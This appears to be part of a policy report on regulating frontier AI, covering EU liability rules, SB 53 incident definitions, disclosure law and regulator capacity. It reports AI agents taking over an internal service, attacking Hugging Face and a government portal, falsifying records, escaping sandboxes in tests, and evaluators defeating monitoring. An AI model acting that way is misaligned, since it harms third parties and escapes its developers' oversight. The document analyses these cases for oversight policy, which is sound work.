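The EU's new Product Liability Directive has rules for cases where nobody can fully explain what went wrong. It treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a family's photographs. The family has to prove that the agent was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. But if the family presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also presumes a defect if the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.

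Disclosure may not be enough when the logs run to millions of words and nobody can explain why the model acted as it did. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the owner only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or the link, and the developer can try to rebut this. A developer of a sound product could lose because it cannot explain its model. That seems fairer than leaving the loss with a family that has even less information, though it will raise the price of some products.

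The Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes property and data used for professional purposes. The disclosure rule also covers only evidence that the developer has, so a company might be tempted to keep fewer logs. Regulators could prevent this by requiring developers to retain logs.

### What better definitions would cost

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI became the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to SB 53. The monitoring OpenAI proposed would cover only conduct that threatened another organisation's confidential information. LawAI proposes a longer list of observable events, including any autonomous cyberattack and any case in which a model circumvents its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. The table applies both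 proposals to four events.

| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's wording | LawAI's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over an internal service and use a message board, June 2026 | Probably not covered | Probably not, because no outside organisation was yet involved | Covered |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
| An agent enters the Australian portal | Probably not | Covered if it could have compromised confidential information | Probably covered |
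| Mythos 5 escapes a deliberately weakened sandbox | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, unless the final text exempts such tests |

OpenAI's wording would cover the attack but probably not the warning in June, even though near-miss rules are meant to cover such warnings. If OpenAI had been required to report the takeover of its internal service, which its staff learned about by June 27, a 15-day deadline would have expired on July 12, when the agents' second round of intrusions was almost over. A 72-hour deadline would have produced a report by June 30, eight days before that round began. California's November recommendations would shorten the deadline further, to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

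An early report would not necessarily have prevented the attack. OpenAI's on-call staff thought the test could continue, and an official reading a short notice might have agreed. Writing a long report would also take staff away from containing the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later, which would keep most of the benefit of a short deadline.

The larger problem is over-reporting. If every sandbox escape needed its own report, a test like Anthropic's would produce about 700 for Mythos 5 (39% of 1,800 scenarios) and 56 even for Mythos 5.2. At two hours each, reading the 700 would take an official most of a year, which could delay their reaching the report about a real company's servers. An exemption could cover escapes that a test was designed to produce, as long as nothing outside the test was affected and the developer reported the total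 every quarter. Without the quarterly totals, officials would not see the fall in escapes from one model to the next, which is more informative than any single escape.

Developers may also avoid looking for near misses if finding one means they must report it and might be sued. LawAI recommends that California require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. For the EU, it discusses a safe harbour like the one in aviation, which shields people who report incidents from sanctions. A broad safe harbour would let a careless company escape punishment by confessing, so the protection should cover the report and leave the conduct open to penalties.

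A shared taxonomy would make reports easier to compare and let a developer complete one form instead of three. OpenAI has called for common global standards. But California, New York and Illinois already share a definition, so its gap exists in all three states. Governments would do better to agree on the facts every report should contain, such as whose computer the model entered, what it had permission to do, which controls failed and what harm followed. Each government could then apply its own threshold to the same record. Agreeing on even those facts would take time, and companies would have to change how they keep logs.

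Adjustable thresholds would let officials respond without waiting for a new statute. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused the trouble in July, and legislators would have to approve any change. The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer directly, according to the California State Assembly. LawAI wants the Office of Emergency Services to be able to add categories of incident by regulation. That would give developers less certainty and lead to more lobbying of the office. A fixed notice period before each change would help, but it would make the process somewhat slower.

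Developers could also design tests around the elements of the law. To find out whether the July attack demonstrated increased risk, OpenAI could rerun the same task 100 times in a properly sealed copy of the environment and count how often agents falsified records or attacked a dummy company. If none did, and the runs were independent and realistic, the true rate would probably be below about 3%. This would mainly take computing power and staff time. As with any fixed test, developers could train their models to pass it. Even if the rate were known to be 3%, a court would still have to decide whether the increase in risk was "material".

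A legal definition needs to be more precise when a mistake in applying it would do more harm. An unnecessary report takes a few hours of work, so a broad category is tolerable for reporting. California's November recommendations would also let officials order a model's immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A mistaken order could cut off thousands of businesses. The proposal would let developers challenge an order in court and would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that works, but "serious risk" is no easier to measure than "materially increased catastrophic risk". If legislators adopt the proposal, they should specify what evidence justifies a shutdown before officials have to decide in an emergency.

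## Whether public agencies can obtain, protect and use the information

A clear legal definition is useful only if an agency can lawfully demand the facts, keep them safe and understand them. Supporters of disclosure, supervision and financial reporting all assume that some agency can do all three. US law lets officials demand most facts about a developer, but their authority to demand predictions is weaker. Finding enough qualified staff and sharing what they learn may be harder than getting the information.

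### Facts and opinions under the First Amendment

The First Amendment protects companies as well as people from having to say things against their will. xAI, which develops the Grok models, relied on this protection when it sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, the state's training-data law.

The outcome of such cases depends largely on how closely the court chooses to examine the law. If a law makes a company state a political or ideological opinion, judges apply strict scrutiny. The state must then prove that it has a compelling reason and that no narrower rule would work, and few laws pass this test. Commercial speech, which includes facts that help customers decide what to buy, gets less protection. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

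In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's challenge to it continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his order. He treated the training summaries as commercial speech because customers could use them to compare models, for example by checking whether one had learned from medical data. But Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would ultimately win, since the evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help customers.

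OpenAI's and Google's summaries are so general that xAI could cite them as proof that customers learn almost nothing from the law. If California demanded more detail, the summaries would be more useful, but xAI could argue more convincingly that they reveal its methods.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on November 18, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by November 28, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports, so California can still enforce the law. Some defenders of free speech support the state. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute, which litigates free-speech cases, argues for a relaxed test when a law brings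 out accurate information about a commercial product.

AB 2013 requires developers to publish information, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require reports that only officials read. The Ninth Circuit has not gone so far as to call free-speech law irrelevant to such reports. *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025) sets out the court's reasoning in a case about an Oregon law that requires drug companies to tell a state agency why they raised certain prices by 10% or more in a year.

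Judge Lucy Koh noted that reports to government, such as tax returns and accident reports, are routine. She preferred the approach of two other appeals courts, which do not treat such reports as compelled speech unless they demand a political or ideological statement. Her court did not have to adopt that approach, because the Oregon reports counted as commercial speech and the law passed intermediate scrutiny. Confidentiality did not protect an earlier California law that required online businesses to report on how their services might harm children. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to that law in 2024 because it required companies to give opinions on a contested subject.

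On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit again distinguished facts from forecasts, this time in a case about climate disclosure. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), it let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found that the state probably cannot make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or assess their financial risks from climate change, a task that requires predictions and subjective judgements. The judges split 2–1, and further review is possible.

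The case did not concern AI, but the frontier laws also require both kinds of statement. The amount of computing used in a training run is a fact about the developer's own activity, much like a company's direct emissions. A summary of catastrophic risk is partly a prediction, and a developer could compare it to the climate forecasts. California could fairly reply that the court objected to the children's law partly because it made companies go beyond opinions about their own products, whereas an AI developer would be assessing a model that it built. The state could also point out that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own danger thresholds. Still, legislators who expect a challenge should require test results and dates wherever these are enough, and put any duty to predict in a separate clause, so that a court could strike down that clause and leave the rest in force.

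### When a fact is a trade secret

xAI also argues that its datasets are trade secrets. Its complaint calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Under the Fifth Amendment the government must pay for private property that it takes, and a trade secret can lose its value as soon as someone publishes it.

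The leading Supreme Court case, from 1984, concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. For some years the law had guaranteed that such data would be kept secret, and the Court held that publishing data from those years could be a taking of property. It was not a taking to publish data that Monsanto had submitted knowing the agency might release it. An AI regulator should therefore tell developers what it may publish before it collects anything.

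Developers also have to specify which secrets they want protected. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Judge Bernal criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A developer that wants a court to protect a particular data-filtering method will have to describe that method, though it can ask to do so in a sealed document.

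Oregon's experience shows the risk of letting companies designate their own trade secrets. The state normally posts drug companies' reports on its website, but it may not post a trade secret unless the public interest requires it. By May 2020, companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports. The number had passed 10,500 by December 2023, according to PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association, and as of Koh's opinion the state had published none of them. The Ninth Circuit rejected PhRMA's argument that any use of the public-interest exception would be an unconstitutional taking, so Oregon may have more power to publish than it uses, though someone would first have to examine the claims.

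In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's plan for a federal law, Khan (2026) sees the same danger in letting developers decide what to redact. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted copy with the regulator, and that the law name someone to settle disputes. Under SB 53, developers keep the unredacted text, so an official has to suspect that something important is missing before asking to see the full version.

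PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to review the Oregon case in February 2026, and xAI filed a brief the following month, according to the Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026). According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, the questions are whether intermediate scrutiny is enough for reports like those Oregon requires, and whether companies in highly regulated industries can reasonably expect protection for their trade secrets. A ruling for PhRMA on either question would weaken reporting laws well beyond medicine, including those for AI.

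### Searching offices and finding the data

Supervisors who want to visit a developer must also respect the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. If a company refuses entry, an inspector generally needs a warrant, though one that is easier to get than a criminal search warrant. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that workplace-safety inspectors can get one without suspecting the company of a violation, provided they chose the company under a neutral plan. A rule that officials visit every frontier developer twice a year would probably count as a neutral plan.

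Inspectors can enter without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In 2015 the US Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, and held that a hotel must be able to contest a police demand for its guest records before a neutral decision-maker. Courts might eventually treat frontier AI as closely regulated, but legislators should not count on it. They could instead provide for a quick hearing and let officials order the company to preserve its logs in the meantime.

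Officials can demand documents more easily than they can search a building. Courts normally enforce an agency's demand if the agency has the authority to investigate, the request is reasonably definite, and the documents are relevant.

A regulator's right to inspect data is of little use if the developer has no complete dataset. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, found that Google raised this problem in a consultation on the EU AI Act. Google wanted developers to give priority to privacy-enhancing technologies, and told EU lawmakers that doing so would make it difficult to "provide direct access to datasets", which the 2021 draft required. With federated learning, for example, a developer can train a model on data that stays on users' phones. The phones send back only adjustments to the model, so the developer never holds the data a regulator would want to inspect.

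Yew and Judge argue that a company can use privacy technologies such as federated learning to put its data out of a regulator's reach, though they do not claim that these technologies fail to protect privacy. A regulator could allow federated learning but require the developer to record which users it selected, what kinds of data their phones held, and how it tested the finished model for problems in that data.

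### Federal attempts to override the states

State agencies could also lose the right to collect this information. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order he also asked for work on a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, and in November 2026 California and New York were still carrying out their AI laws.

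Congress could override the states, as both Anthropic's draft bill and OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 propose. OpenAI's plan would build a federal law from the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, then stop states from regulating the same risks.

Khan objects to OpenAI's plan mainly because Congress can cancel state duties as soon as a bill takes effect, while the tests, definitions and qualified auditors the plan depends on do not exist yet. Khan compares this with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. During a similar delay for AI, California could stop receiving incident reports and internal-use summaries before any federal office was ready to take them. Congress could avoid this by keeping state duties in force until the federal office has settled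 its definitions and begun accepting reports.

### What a leak would cost

The theft of model weights would do more lasting harm than the theft of any other material an agency might hold. A list of ways to get past a model's safeguards is dangerous until the developer blocks them. A developer's financial plans are less dangerous to the public, but traders and competitors would pay for them.

Hackers have stolen commercial information from government systems and may have accessed security information. In 2016 they broke into the SEC's filing system and took companies' results before publication. Traders made at least $4.1 million from them, according to the SEC. In January 2024 intruders got into a system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their own weak points. The agency found no evidence that the intruders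 had copied anything, but warned the plants that the intruders might have had access to their information. Protecting other organisations from hackers is that agency's main job, so an ordinary regulator should not assume that it would do better.

Officials have several ways to reduce the risk, and each makes their work harder in a different way.

| Protection | What it prevents | What remains at risk | Effect on the regulator's work |
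|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room at the agency, with no internet connection | Theft over the internet | Theft by someone with permission to enter | Work is slow, and running a large model there takes expensive chips |
| Inspection at the developer's offices | Theft of the original files from the agency | Inspectors' notes and reports | The developer can see which files inspectors open and guess what they suspect |
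| Redaction before filing | Theft of the removed passages from the agency | Everything left in the document | Officials cannot check what they cannot read |
| Exemption from public-records laws | Lawful requests from competitors and journalists | Theft by hackers or staff | Outsiders cannot judge how well the agency uses the material |

Inspecting a model's weights at the developer's offices is worth the trouble, but for contracts and accounts a confidential filing is usually enough. When someone discovers a weakness in a model's safeguards, the agency could keep the details in a secure room until the developer fixes it, then delete everything except a short description.

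Exemptions from public-records laws need careful drafting. Koh points out that these laws can make a report public even if the law that required the report doesn't address publication. An exemption should also cover anyone who works for the regulator. New York, for example, plans to have a university research centre review developers' safety frameworks. If the state sends the centre unredacted material, that material needs the same protection there as in a government office.

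### Staff, pay and the pace of releases

The agencies that would review this information differ greatly in size. In 2025 the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, though many of them worked on research funding and industrial policy rather than supervision. The UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it advertised research posts paying up to £145,000. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has worked with much less; in 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor. US federal rules cap most government salaries at just under $200,000, while developers have advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, excluding shares.

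In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Its staff are used to urgent warnings at any hour, but judging a report about AI agents in a sandbox takes different skills. New York has set up a specialist body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT). The centre at Binghamton University that will help DIGIT has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. Spread over five years, that would be $11 million a year, slightly more than Congress set aside for CAISI's predecessor.

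The UK institute shows that a government can recruit skilled evaluators if it pays them well, and the number needed may be fairly small. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, or about one every eleven weeks. If five developers kept up that pace, officials would have about 24 models a year to evaluate. If each evaluation took a team of five people three weeks, which is how long METR and Redwood spent trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring, the work would take 72 weeks of a team's time a year, so two teams could do it. With separate pairs of teams for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, an agency would need 30 evaluators. At $400,000 each, they would cost $12 million a year, or about 0.04% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. CAISI could not pay that much under the normal salary cap or within its predecessor's budget, so Congress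 would have to change both.

This estimate assumes that releases are evenly spaced. If three developers submitted models on the same day, the two biology teams would evaluate the first two and start the third after three weeks. A 30-day deadline would leave them nine days for an evaluation that takes 21. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, and CAISI could not block the release even if it finished in time. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to enforce it. A law could instead extend the deadline once when developers submit several models at once, though developers would then have a reason to avoid launching at the same time as their rivals.

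Money would not solve every problem. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its tests together with the companies it evaluates, because they have the models and most of the expertise. Khan notes that the government could acquire both itself and treats joint development as a way to move faster. Once its staff had learned how the tests work, an agency that started this way could at least write its own questions.

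### Who else may see it

Even a well-staffed safety office would have only some of the government's information about a developer. Suppose the office learns in May that an unreleased model has failed a test. Suppose also that the SEC knows the developer must pay its suppliers $20 billion by July, and that the FTC has a contract requiring it to launch its next model on a partner's cloud by the end of June. None of these facts would be alarming alone, but an official who saw all three would know that managers were under heavy pressure to release the model, and would want to see the next test result.

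Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share information with one another as a first step. New York, which will soon receive confidential reports on the models that developers use internally, would pass safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The idea suits New York because DIGIT belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services. State financial regulators already exchange licensing and examination records electronically, so they have working accounts and rules about who may read what. A state with no frontier AI law could then learn about a dangerous internal model.

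The platform would not remove every legal barrier, even between states. New York can exempt a report from its own public-records law but not from another state's. If the other state published the report, the developer could argue, as Monsanto did, that it had provided the information under a promise of secrecy. New York would therefore need a binding promise of secrecy from each state that received its reports.

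Sharing with federal agencies is harder. US merger law bars the FTC and the Justice Department from disclosing the documents that companies file before a merger, with narrow exceptions. Two federal appeals courts held in 1985 that the FTC could not give them even to state attorneys general. If the cloud contract in the example had come from a merger filing, the FTC could not send it to New York unless the developer agreed. Classified information is also hard to share. Khan points out that using the government's intelligence to evaluate models would require security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form. CAISI might know that a foreign government was trying to steal a model's weights but be unable to tell a state office that had asked for the developer's security plan.

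States can avoid some of these barriers by requesting the document from the company instead of from the other agency. Since 2025, Washington and Colorado have required some companies to send the state attorney general a copy of their federal merger filing. A frontier AI law could likewise require developers to send the safety office any contract that limits when or where they may release a model. Each extra copy increases the risk of a leak, so the office should request only the contracts that could affect a release.
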